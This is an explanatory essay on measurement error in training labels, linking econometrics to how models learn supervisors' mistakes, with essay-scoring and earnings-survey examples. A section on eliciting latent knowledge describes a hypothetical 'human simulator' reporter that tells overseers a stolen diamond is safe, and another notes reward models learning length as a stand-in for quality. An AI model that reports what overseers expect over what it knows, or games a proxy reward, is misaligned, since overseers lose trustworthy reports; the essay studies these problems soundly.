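# Classical and Non-Classical Measurement Error in Outcomes as a Model of Supervisor Error

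## The problem: training a model on labels that contain mistakes

Measurement error in an outcome is the difference between its recorded value and its true value. Econometrics, the branch of economics that fits statistical models to data, distinguishes two kinds. Classical error is unrelated to the other variables in the analysis, so it makes estimates noisier but leaves them right on average. Non-classical error is related to those variables and can make estimates wrong on average, however much data the analyst collects. The distinction also applies to machine learning, because many models learn from labels written by a fallible person or a weaker model.

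A teacher who scores essays from 1 to 6 might, without noticing, give long essays higher scores than they deserve. If a school trains a model on several thousand of these scores and then uses it to mark essays in the teacher's place, the model may have learned the teacher's preference for length rather than how to recognize good writing.

A scorer that uses only the length of an essay can agree with human scores nearly as well as a second human rater does. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between human score and length in 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The shortest fifth of the essays had a mean score of 1.88, and the longest fifth had a mean of 4.07. Rangel and Davalos also built a scorer that uses only length, with the cutoffs between scores set from 100 human-scored essays. Its agreement with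 the human scores was 0.688 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between two human raters on the same dataset is 0.745.

The raters may still be right, because developing an argument takes space and longer essays may be better. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two explanations using 2,389 English essays by secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. The students' proficiency in English and some background variables explained 38% of the variance in trained raters' scores, and adding length explained a further 24%. That suggests bias, though the proficiency measures were incomplete and part of the 24% may be real quality. In a second study, they gave 84 trainee teachers a set of essays in which length and expert score were unrelated. The trainees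 gave the long essays lower scores, mainly when the essays were weak. Either the trainees undervalue length or the experts overvalue it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Fleckenstein and colleagues lean towards the experts, because nobody has a better measure of writing quality. They also point out that automated scoring systems are typically modelled on human ratings, and so reproduce the raters' bias.

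### Terms

The teacher is the *supervisor*: the person, rule or weaker model that supplies the training labels. The model that learns from those labels is the *student*. The *true outcome*, Y, is the quantity the student should predict, here the score an essay deserves. The *reported label*, W, is what the supervisor writes down in place of Y. The *supervisor error* is the difference,

$$e = W - Y,$$

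so a positive error means that the supervisor overrated the essay. The *student inputs*, X, are everything the student can use when it predicts: one number for the length-only scorer, the full text for a language model. A *cue* is a feature that moves the supervisor's label without a matching change in the true outcome. Length is a cue for the teacher in the example to the extent that the teacher pays more for it than it is worth.

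Regression estimates the average label W at each value of the inputs X, written E[W | X]. If two essays have identical inputs but different scores, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of those scores. Linear regression fits a straight line to these averages, while a neural network trained to minimize squared error estimates the same averages with a much more flexible curve.

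An estimator can be judged by its bias, variance and consistency. Bias is the difference between the average of its estimates over many samples and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Variance is how much the estimates vary from one sample to the next. An estimator is consistent if its estimates get arbitrarily close to that quantity as the sample grows.

Suppose 600-word essays deserve a 4 on average, but the teacher gives them 4.5 on average, a bit more on a good day and a bit less on a bad one. The student's estimate may be well above or below 4.5 with ten such essays, but will be very close to 4.5 with ten thousand. The extra data averages out the teacher's moods but not the half point added for length. The student is therefore a consistent estimator of the teacher's average score, but not of the average score the essays deserve.

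### The textbook result, and the part of it a student needs

Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, gives the standard derivation in two lines. Let the true outcome be a straight-line function of the regressors (the explanatory variables) plus a disturbance u, so that Y = βX + u. The analyst observes W = Y + e and therefore fits

$$W = \beta X + (u + e).$$

If e is unrelated to X, it only makes the disturbance larger. Least squares still finds β on average, but the coefficient has a wider margin of error and the regression explains a smaller share of the variance. The usual assumption is that the error is statistically independent of each explanatory variable, according to Wooldridge's textbook, which Mark (2003) quotes on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata.

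Classical error in a regressor causes *attenuation*, the shrinkage of an estimated effect towards zero, which Hausman reports calling the "Iron Law of Econometrics" at MIT. Classical error in the outcome of a linear regression does not, and the two cases are easy to confuse. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) correctly applies the term "non-classical" to errors in labels from language models, but it describes classical error as attenuating coefficients, which is true when the noisy label is a regressor but not when it is the outcome of a linear regression.

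When the error in the outcome varies with the regressors, the coefficient estimates are no longer protected from bias, as *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) explains for survey data. This is true even if the errors average zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a language model stands in for survey respondents from two political groups. If the groups are equal in size and the model's answers are half a point too high for one and half a point too low for the other, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by a full point.

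The full classical assumption is stronger than a student needs. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, define it as requiring that the error in measuring a variable be uncorrelated with its true value, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in measuring those other variables. They report that real survey errors quite often violate the first condition because they are negatively correlated with the true value. In one validation study, Bound, Brown and colleagues found this pattern when they matched people's reports of their earnings to Social Security records. It produces some bias when earnings are the outcome.

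A student needs only the average supervisor error to be the same at every value of the student's inputs, meaning E[e | X] is constant. Such error is *classical for* those inputs. Error whose average changes with the inputs is *non-classical* for them, and a student can learn to predict it.

The constant does not have to be zero. If a teacher gives every essay half a point too much, the student's predictions all rise by half a point and their order stays the same. But for a flexible student, it is not enough for the error to be uncorrelated with the inputs. Suppose a teacher overrates very short and very long essays by the same amount and underrates those in between. The error may then be uncorrelated with length. If it is, a straight line fitted on length still has the right slope, but a neural network learns the teacher's U-shaped error.

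The condition about the true value matters only through the student's inputs. If a teacher pulls every score towards the middle, strong essays get too little and weak ones too much. A student will learn some of that compression if its inputs help to predict quality, but not if they carry no information about it. A student can also learn an error that is uncorrelated with the true score. For example, if a teacher favours neat handwriting that has nothing to do with quality, a student trained on scans of the pages can learn that preference, but one trained on typed transcripts cannot, unless something else in the text helps to predict the handwriting. The third condition, about errors in the other variables, needs no separate treatment, because the student predicts from its inputs as they come, noise included, and all that matters is whether e is predictable from those inputs.

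| Econometrics | Training a model | The essay case |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the outcome | True outcome (true label), Y | The score the essay deserves |
| Survey report | Supervisor's label, W | The teacher's score |
| Reporting error | Supervisor error, e | Points too many or too few |
| Regressors | Student inputs, X | Word count, or the whole text |
| Biased coefficient | Learned mistake | Extra credit for length |

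The largest practical difference is in the regressors row. An economist picks a few regressors to estimate the coefficient on one of them, whereas a language model gets the whole text and its users want good predictions. An error that is classical with respect to age and years of schooling can easily be non-classical with respect to 600 words of prose, because the prose contains much more that might have swayed the supervisor.

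### When the student is stronger than the supervisor

Chatbot developers face the essay problem too. Many train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then tune the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), annotators tend to choose the longer response, and the resulting surplus of long responses among the preferred ones lets reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality.

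A developer can spot a problem with length by looking at the responses, but the problem is harder when the student knows things its supervisor cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people judge its plans from camera footage. The system's internal model of events may represent facts that the footage does not show, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake. The developers want to train a *reporter*, a component that reads this internal model and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" Their training labels are the answers people give after watching the footage.

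Two very different reporters fit such labels. The *direct translator* puts into words what the internal model represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two give the same answers on cases where people are always right. When a plan to steal the diamond is too clever for the people watching to detect, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

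In the terms above, the translator predicts Y and the simulator predicts W. Christiano and colleagues observe that the simulator can achieve a lower training loss by copying systematic errors in the labels, while the translator is penalised for being right where the labels are wrong. The econometric condition makes "systematic" precise, at least for numerical labels and squared error. The simulator gains from modelling the human exactly when the supervisor error is predictable, meaning that its average is nonzero for some values of the student's inputs. If the average is zero at every value, the best prediction of Y is also the best prediction of W.

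Christiano and colleagues set aside label errors. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and thought it was harder to make training produce the translator when the labels are perfect and both reporters fit them equally well. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, they thought, training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. That rate may be achievable for simple factual questions that people check with great care. Essay scores and preference judgments have much higher error rates, so for ordinary training data, label errors are the first problem to solve.

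*HumanDec* (2026) gives a small demonstration, in image classification, that models can learn human mistakes. It compared models trained on people's answers with models trained on the correct answers. The models trained on people's answers predicted new human choices better in all 36 combinations of model, data split and random seed, and they were better at predicting which wrong category people would pick. Training on correct labels gave higher accuracy in 22 of the comparisons, training on human labels did so in two, and the other 12 were too close to call.

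Nobody can yet run the corresponding experiment with people supervising a model far beyond them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore proposed a substitute at OpenAI, with a small model in the place of the human:

1. Train a small model on true labels and let it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model on the small model's labels. This is the student.
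3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling for what the student could have done.

Testing all three against the truth gives the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies all its supervisor's answers scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on true labels scores 1.

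The regression view implies that the student should learn to copy the small model's mistakes. The small model computes its label from the same text that the student reads, so in principle the text determines every mistake. Burns and colleagues also conclude that, with unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, their students usually beat their supervisors. According to the theory summarized in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), this is because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

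More recent work still uses PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that would raise it. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

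A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong student may not already have features for imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, including human misjudgment. Their students were also pretrained on a great deal of text by competent people, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Both differences may make it easier for a student to outperform its supervisor in the experiment than when the supervisor is human.

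## How label error passes into what the student learns

### A student that fits a straight line

The simplest student sees one input, such as the length of an essay, and fits a straight line to the labels by least squares. As the data grow, the slope of that line approaches the covariance of the input and the label, divided by the variance of the input. (The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation.) Since W = Y + e, the covariance splits in two:

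$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, W)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, e)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

A student trained on the true labels Y would learn the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), where X is the input. The supervisor error e shifts the student's slope by Cov(X, e)/Var(X), which is the slope from regressing e on X. If the error has no linear relation to the input, the student learns the right slope, however large the individual errors are.

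In an example from Wooldridge, firms that receive a grant to train their workers might underreport their scrap rate, the share of output they throw away, to make the grant seem to have worked. The error is then negatively related to the grant, and the training programme looks more effective than it was.

With several inputs, let X be a matrix with one row per case and a column of ones for the intercept, and let W, Y and e be columns of numbers. The least-squares coefficients are

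$$(X'X)^{-1}X'W = (X'X)^{-1}X'Y + (X'X)^{-1}X'e.$$

*Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) derives a more general formula that also allows for errors in the regressors. Error in the outcome contributes the same bias there as it does here, equal to the coefficients from regressing that error on X.

Label error can bias the estimated effect of an input that did not cause the error. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, show this with forest maps, where the supervisor is a model that reads satellite images. They simulated 20,000 places and assigned forest cover at random, so roads had no true effect on it. They then made roads less common, and the images greener than the real forest warranted, in places where a hidden variable, such as the steepness of the ground,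 was high. A regression of predicted forest cover on roads produced a false negative effect, with a bias of magnitude 0.025. The hidden variable caused the error, but the regression omitted it, so the road coefficient absorbed the error.

The same thing happened with real data from West Africa. The model's errors averaged zero overall, but they varied with distance from the nearest road, and the regression overstated how much forest cover falls near roads.

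### A worked example

Suppose essays come in five equally common lengths: 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 words. Measured in hundreds of words, length has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2. For a given length, deserved scores have an average of 1 + 0.5 × length and a variance of 0.5. Scores can be fractional, to keep the arithmetic simple.

The first teacher's errors are independent of everything else, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The covariance of length and deserved score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the errors add nothing to it, so the student's slope is 1/2 = 0.5, which is correct.

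Now suppose the teacher makes the same random errors but also favors longer essays. On average, 400-word essays get the right score, and each further hundred words adds an undeserved quarter point. The covariance of length and error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the student's slope becomes (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

| Length in words | Average deserved score | Average label, independent error | Average label, error rising with length |
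|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 600 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 700 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

With 25 essays from the second teacher, a typical 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.47 to 1.03, which includes the true 0.5. With 1,000 essays it would run from about 0.71 to 0.79, which excludes 0.5. The larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about regressors labelled by AI, citing earlier work by Battaglia and colleagues.

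### Any student trained on squared error

The argument does not depend on straight lines. Among all the cases that share the same input values, the average label is the average true outcome plus the average error:

$$E[W \mid X] = E[Y \mid X] + E[e \mid X]$$

As its data grow, a flexible student trained to minimize squared error approaches the average label given X, which is the right answer plus E[e | X], where e is the supervisor's error. The term E[e | X] is the student's *transmitted error*, the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and therefore copies. For a student restricted to straight lines, the transmitted error is the straight line that best fits e.

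Errors that depend on things the student cannot see affect what it learns only through their average, given the inputs it can see. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) studies a two-stage procedure in which a first model produces labels with the help of extra variables, and a second model learns from those labels without the extra variables. The first model's predictions affect the second model through their average over the extra variables, given the inputs that both models have. This averaging cannot increase the mean square error in the labels, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality). If e is the label error and X is the shared inputs, the mean square of E[e | X] is at most the mean square of e.

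To find what the transmitted error costs, write f(X) for E[Y | X] and b(X) for E[e | X]. A student trained on true labels would predict f(X), while one trained on the supervisor's labels predicts f(X) + b(X). The second student's mean squared error on the truth is

$$E[(Y - f - b)^2] = E[(Y - f)^2] - 2E[(Y - f)\,b] + E[b^2].$$

The middle term is zero, because Y − f averages zero at every value of the inputs, while b is a fixed number there. The mean square of b is its variance plus the square of its mean, and its mean is just the mean error. So

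$$E[(Y - f - b)^2] = E[(Y - f)^2] + \mathrm{Var}(E[e \mid X]) + (E[e])^2.$$

This expression describes a student with unlimited data, so the sample size does not appear in it. The last two terms are the error added by learning from the supervisor.

In the essay example, a student trained on true labels has a mean squared error of 0.5, because length leaves that much of the deserved score unexplained. The teacher who favors long essays adds 0.125 through the variance of the average error and 0.0625 through its mean, since this teacher's scores are a quarter point too high overall. The total is 0.6875, more than a third higher than with true labels.

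If a teacher overrates every essay by the same amount c, the variance term is zero and the student's squared error rises by only c². A student that fits a linear model learns the wrong intercept but the right slopes, and anyone who knows c can correct the predictions by subtracting it.

The same algebra shows when a student will be more accurate than its supervisor. The supervisor's own mean squared error is

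$$E[e^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(e \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[e \mid X]) + (E[e])^2.$$

The last two terms are the same as the student's. With unlimited data, a flexible student therefore beats its supervisor if the supervisor's unpredictable error has a larger variance than the part of the truth that the inputs leave unexplained. In the essay example both variances are 0.5, so student and supervisor tie. A student can beat its supervisor without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic mistakes, because it does not reproduce the supervisor's unpredictable error.

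Testing the student on more labels from the same supervisor can easily hide the harm from label error. In the example, length explains a third of the variance in the scores of the teacher with independent errors and 53% for the teacher that favors length, while it would explain 50% with true labels. The student with the wrong slope therefore has the best fit of the three when each is tested on labels from its own source. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) likewise warns that a model can do well on a proxy label without being accurate on the true one if the difference between the two is not random. It suggests that label bias has received less attention than other problems perhaps because researchers often assume that the difference is random.

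All of this holds for squared error. A student that minimizes absolute error estimates medians, and errors that average zero can still shift the median. For example, a teacher's errors might average zero because the teacher marks nine essays in ten slightly too low and the tenth far too high.

### How unrelated must the error be?

People often describe harmless error as "random" or "unrelated to the inputs", which could mean any of three conditions. Independence requires the whole distribution of the error to be the same at every value of the inputs. A constant conditional mean, which is the condition for classical error, requires only the average error to be the same at every value. Zero correlation requires only that the error has no linear trend in any input. Independence implies a constant conditional mean, which implies zero correlation, but neither converse is true in general.

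| Condition on the supervisor error | Slopes of a straight-line student | Flexible student | Usual standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation with each input | Right | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Constant mean given the inputs | Right | Right, up to a constant | Can be wrong |
| Independent of the inputs and the disturbance | Right | Right, up to a constant | Right, if the disturbance has constant variance |

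Suppose the teacher with the U-shaped error makes average errors of 0.5, −0.25, −0.5, −0.25 and 0.5, from the shortest essays to the longest. These errors are uncorrelated with length, so only a flexible student learns them, and they add 0.175 to its mean squared error.

Even the straight-line student learns the right slope only as long as the mix of essay lengths stays the same. If the school trains it only on essays of 500 words or more, the average errors are −0.5, −0.25 and 0.5, which rise with length and double the student's slope to 1. Errors with a constant conditional mean avoid this problem, because their average is the same at every value of the inputs, however common each value is.

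The usual standard errors rely on a further assumption, that the spread of the errors is the same everywhere. Wooldridge considers a survey of family saving and suggests that families with higher incomes may report their saving more accurately. If the average error is the same at all incomes but its spread is smaller at higher incomes, a regression of saving on income still gives the right slope. The usual standard errors will be wrong, but analysts can use standard errors that allow for unequal spread.

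Errors can also be related to each other. If a teacher marks thirty essays in one bad mood, the marks contain much less information than if the essays had been marked on different days, and the standard errors need to reflect that. Sanford and colleagues recommend similar adjustments for satellite predictions, whose errors may be related across neighbouring places or over time. These adjustments give the analyst a more accurate idea of how far off the estimates could be, but they don't change what the student predicts.

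For some labels, the error also cannot be fully independent of the truth. If the label is yes or no, a true yes can only be mislabelled as no, and a true no only as yes, so the error must depend on the truth.

### The price of classical error

Classical error still costs labels. In a large sample with one input, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

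where σ²ᵤ is the variance of the disturbance (the scatter of true outcomes around the line), σ²ₑ is the variance of the supervisor error, and n is the number of labelled cases. To match the precision of true labels, the analyst needs 1 + σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ times as many cases. If the two variances are equal, as for the teacher with independent errors, that means twice as many: 2,000 of this teacher's scores give the same standard error, about 0.016, as 1,000 true scores.

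If unmarked essays are free, a marking budget is better spent on marking more essays than on having a second teacher mark each one. Averaging two independent marks halves the error variance but does not reduce the disturbance. With a budget of 2,000 marks, marking 1,000 essays twice gives a slope with 50% more variance than marking 2,000 essays once. If both teachers favor longer essays, neither plan removes that bias.

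The formula adds the two variances because it assumes that the error and the disturbance are uncorrelated. Sanford and colleagues write out the covariance term, then set it to zero. For some supervisors it is clearly not zero. For example, a teacher might give every essay the average deserved score for its length. This teacher misses everything that makes one 500-word essay better than another, so the error cancels the disturbance. The scores lie on the true line, and a student that sees only length could learn the right slope from two essays of different lengths. Labels with large errors can therefore be better training data than true labels, at least for a student with few inputs.

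### Error in an input

Classical error does more harm in an input than in an outcome. Suppose someone records the length of each essay with an independent error, so that the student sees Z = X + η instead of X. The covariance of Z with the outcome is the same as that of X, but the variance of Z is larger. The slope on Z is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)} = \beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)},$$

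where β is the slope on the true length. Noise in the outcome leaves both the covariance and the variance of the input alone, so it causes no attenuation. If the error in the word counts has the same variance as length itself, the slope in the essay example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and more essays will not bring it back.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that with several inputs, classical error adds a matrix Σ to X′X, where Σ depends on the variances and covariances of the errors. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients on purpose, has a similar form. Attenuation can be large in practice. Hausman cites Card's review of studies on how much schooling raises earnings, in which mismeasured schooling often biased the estimate downwards by 25 to 33%. He adds that if the outcome also contains classical error, the estimate becomes less precise but the attenuation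 stays the same.

Attenuation is a bigger problem for economists than for someone training a student. The economist wants the effect of true schooling, so the shrunken coefficient is wrong. But the student has to predict from the noisy word count, and the shrunken slope gives the best straight-line prediction because a high recorded count is partly a counting error. If the noise changes after training, that slope is no longer the best one. A student that learned from sloppy counts and then receives exact ones will give length too little weight.

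The position of the label matters again when researchers use a model's labels as a regressor in a later analysis. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that ignoring the errors can bias the later estimates even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. One reason is that the errors may not be classical. In the LinkedIn data that *Who Is the Regression About?* analyses, the treated cases mislabeled as untreated were the better-paid ones, and those errors accounted for the whole bias. An accuracy figure does not show which cases are wrong, which is as much a problem for training labels as for labels in a regression.

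### Errors that follow the inputs and errors that follow the truth

A teacher who likes long essays and a teacher who avoids extreme scores both distort the slope on length, but for different reasons. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, separate the two in a linear regression. Let β now be the list of coefficients that true labels would give. Regress the supervisor error on the inputs and the true outcome together:

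$$e = X\alpha + \gamma Y + r$$

Here α measures how the error changes with the inputs when the true outcome is held fixed, γ measures how it changes with the true outcome when the inputs are held fixed, and r is what remains. Substituting this into W = Y + e gives their Proposition 1: the coefficients learned from the supervisor's labels are

$$(1 + \gamma)\beta + \alpha.$$

The distortion is d = γβ + α, which equals the coefficients from regressing e on X alone. (Mikhaeil and colleagues define the error in their text as truth minus proxy, but the formula needs proxy minus truth, the sign used here.)

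Proposition 2 concerns the student's mistakes. For a single case with inputs x, including a constant 1, and a prediction Ŵ,

$$E[x\,(Y - \hat{W})] = -E[xx']\,d.$$

A regression on true labels would leave errors with no linear relation to the inputs, so the left-hand side would be zero. For the teacher that favors length, the covariance between length and the student's error against the true labels is −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, because the student overrates long essays relative to short ones. In medicine, such errors can lead to some groups getting less care. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In their analysis, models trained on diagnoses underestimate everyone's risk of diabetes, and models that use insurance status underestimate it most for uninsured people, who already have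 the worst access to care.

Proposition 3 gives a lower bound on the cost. Per case, the mean squared error on the truth satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{W} \ge \mathrm{MSE}_{Y} + d'E[xx']\,d,$$

where the subscripts show which labels the regression used. The added term is the mean square of the student's transmitted error, so this is the earlier identity for a student restricted to straight lines. It is an inequality only because a finite sample also lets the regression fit some of the supervisor's random noise. In the essay example with 1,000 essays, that noise adds 0.001 to the mean squared error, while the taste for length adds 0.1875. The noise term shrinks towards zero as the number of essays grows, and the inequality approaches an equality.

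An error that depends only on the true outcome multiplies every slope by 1 + γ. Errors in reported earnings are negatively related to true earnings, so they shrink the slopes towards zero. From workers' reports and company records, Bound and colleagues estimate that a regression could understate the effects of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17% for this reason. Classical error in a regressor also shrinks slopes towards zero, but here the cause is non-classical error in the outcome.

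The two kinds of error can also cancel. Suppose a teacher compresses scores by a fifth, so that γ = −0.2, and also adds an undeserved 0.1 points per hundred words. The slope on length is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is correct, so a student that sees only length learns the correct slope. A student that can also judge quality from the text will learn to mark down good essays and reward padding. The school cannot tell from the scores alone whether the teacher is biased, because an unbiased teacher could produce the same slope on length.

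## Identifying the kind of error a supervisor makes

To predict what a student will learn from a supervisor, we need to know how the supervisor's errors arise. Most supervisor errors are of five kinds: random slips, reports pulled towards the average, best guesses from limited evidence, errors driven by a cue, and one-sided errors. Economists have good evidence on several of these because they can often check survey answers against employer or government records.

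### Random slips

Sometimes the supervisor knows the right answer and writes down a different one. A teacher adds up the marks for each part of an essay and gets the sum wrong, too high as often as too low. Then

$$W = Y + \varepsilon,$$

where ε averages zero and is unrelated both to the true outcome and to anything the student sees. Slips are classical for every set of inputs, and their only cost is that the school needs more labels.

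Slips also make labels more spread out than the truth, because Var(W) = Var(Y) + Var(ε). If a supervisor's labels vary less than the true outcomes do, slips cannot fully explain the errors. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, gives the extreme case of a recorder who writes down the same number every time. The classical model cannot describe this error, even though the number is a poor measurement of something that varies.

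Some careless mistakes are not slips in this sense. Suppose a teacher enters one mark in ten on the wrong line of the mark sheet, so that an essay receives the mark of another, random essay. That mark will usually be too high for a weak essay and too low for a strong one.

### Reports pulled towards the average

The misplaced marks are an example of an error that depends on the true outcome. If μ is the average true outcome and k is a number between 0 and 1, the general form is

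$$e = -k(Y - \mu) + \varepsilon.$$

Adding Y to both sides gives W = (1 − k)Y + kμ + ε. If ε averages zero at every value of the student inputs, then

$$E[W \mid X] = (1-k)\,E[Y \mid X] + k\mu,$$

so every slope shrinks by the factor 1 − k, which is the 1 + γ of Mikhaeil and colleagues with γ = −k. For the teacher who misplaces one mark in ten, k is 0.1. A teacher who avoids extreme scores may have a larger k. In the essay example, where deserved scores average 3.5, a k of 0.2 means that 700-word essays get 4.3 on average instead of 4.5 and 300-word essays get 2.7 instead of 2.5. The slope on length falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The student still ranks essays correctly, but if the school gives a prize for every predicted score above 5, it will give too few.

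People's survey answers about their earnings are compressed in a similar way. Duncan and Hill compared the earnings reported by 418 workers at a large unionized manufacturer with the company's payroll. *Are Earnings Inequality and Mobility Overstated?* (Gottschalk and Huynh, 2006), which reviews these studies, reports that the variance of the errors was 30% of the variance of payroll earnings in 1981 and 15% in 1982. The errors pulled reports towards the average, and Bound, Brown and colleagues found the same pattern among workers who had stayed with the company until 1986.

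Workers at one plant earn similar amounts, so a given error looks large next to the differences in their pay. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) instead used a national sample from the Current Population Survey, in which American households report each March what they earned in the previous year. Bound and Krueger linked the answers from 1977 and 1978 to the payroll-tax records that employers file with the Social Security Administration. Of 27,485 heads of household, 2,924 men and 465 women remained after failed matches and exclusions.

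Among men, the correlation between the error and true earnings (both in logarithms) was more negative than −0.40 in each year. The estimated covariances imply a k of about 0.19 for 1976 and 0.20 for 1977. Among women, the correlation was close to zero.

The men's figures depend on Bound and Krueger's assumption that log earnings were normally distributed. They used it to estimate earnings above the taxable maximum, $16,500 in 1977, because Social Security recorded earnings only up to that limit and nearly half the men earned more. For the 1,575 men below the limit in both years, the implied k is smaller but still positive, at 0.16 and 0.13.

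Errors in the records could also create a false pull. If a record is too high by accident, the worker appears to earn more than he does and to have under-reported his earnings. If the record is T = Y + τ, where τ is independent noise, the covariance of W − T with T includes −Var(τ). Bound and Krueger doubt that this explains their result, because the women's data show almost no pull and there is no obvious reason for women's records to be more accurate than men's. The problem is common, though. A school that checks its teacher against a second reader's scores will find that the teacher seems to compress scores, even if the only error is noise in the second reader's scores.

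When Bound and Krueger regressed the men's errors on schooling, age, race, marital status and other common explanatory variables, these variables explained only 1 to 2% of the variance. The coefficient on a year of schooling was 0.000 in one year and −0.002 in the other, which is tiny compared with the several percent that a year of schooling typically adds to earnings. If the formula above holds, a k of 0.2 should make a regression of reported earnings on schooling understate the effect of schooling by a fifth, but Bound and Krueger concluded that the errors cause little bias when earnings are the outcome.

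The formula fails here because it assumes that ε is unrelated to the inputs. The men's reports seem to be closer than the true values to the average for men of similar age and schooling, rather than to the average for everyone. If a teacher pulls each score towards the average for essays of the same length, so that e = −k(Y − E[Y | X]) + ε with length as X, the average error is zero at every length and the slope on length is right. The school therefore needs to know which average its teacher pulls scores towards before it applies the factor 1 − k.

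### Best guesses from limited evidence

Someone who only partly remembers last year's pay has good reason to report something close to what similar people earn. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, study reports like this, where the recorded value is the best prediction of the true value given some evidence. In the working-paper version, Hyslop and Imbens (2000) suggest that people who know they are unsure may take the question "What is the value of this variable?" to mean "What is your best estimate?"

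Let Z be everything the supervisor takes into account. The label and the error are

$$W = E[Y \mid Z], \qquad e = E[Y \mid Z] - Y.$$

Nothing in Z can predict this error, because a supervisor who could predict it would have changed the label. The label is itself computed from Z, so the error is uncorrelated with the label. And since Y = W − e,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, Y) = -\mathrm{Var}(e), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

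Classical error is uncorrelated with the truth and correlated with the report. *Best-guess error* is correlated with the truth but not with the report, and its effects on a regression are also the reverse of classical error's. Hyslop and Imbens show that it causes no bias when it is in the regressor, but biases the coefficient towards zero when it is in the outcome. The working paper adds that the result depends on what the reporter knew and on how the errors are related to each other, and that coefficients can also be too large.

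A best guess can look the same as a pull towards the overall average. Suppose a teacher skims each essay and forms an impression S = Y + ν, where ν is independent noise with a quarter of the variance of Y. If the teacher has no other evidence, the best linear guess is μ + 0.8(S − μ), which is the earlier formula with k = 0.2. Compression can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty. The two kinds of error differ when the teacher also knows something that predicts quality, because a best guess then moves towards the average for essays of that sort rather than the overall average.

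The men in Bound and Krueger's data fit the best-guess pattern well. A regression of their true earnings on their reported earnings gives a slope of 1.02 for 1976 and 0.97 for 1977, and exact best guesses would give 1. Men also know their own age and schooling, which would explain why their errors hardly vary with either. Only about a third of the men answered the survey themselves, and another member of the household usually answered for the rest. The men who answered for themselves were hardly more accurate than the whole group, which fits the pattern less well.

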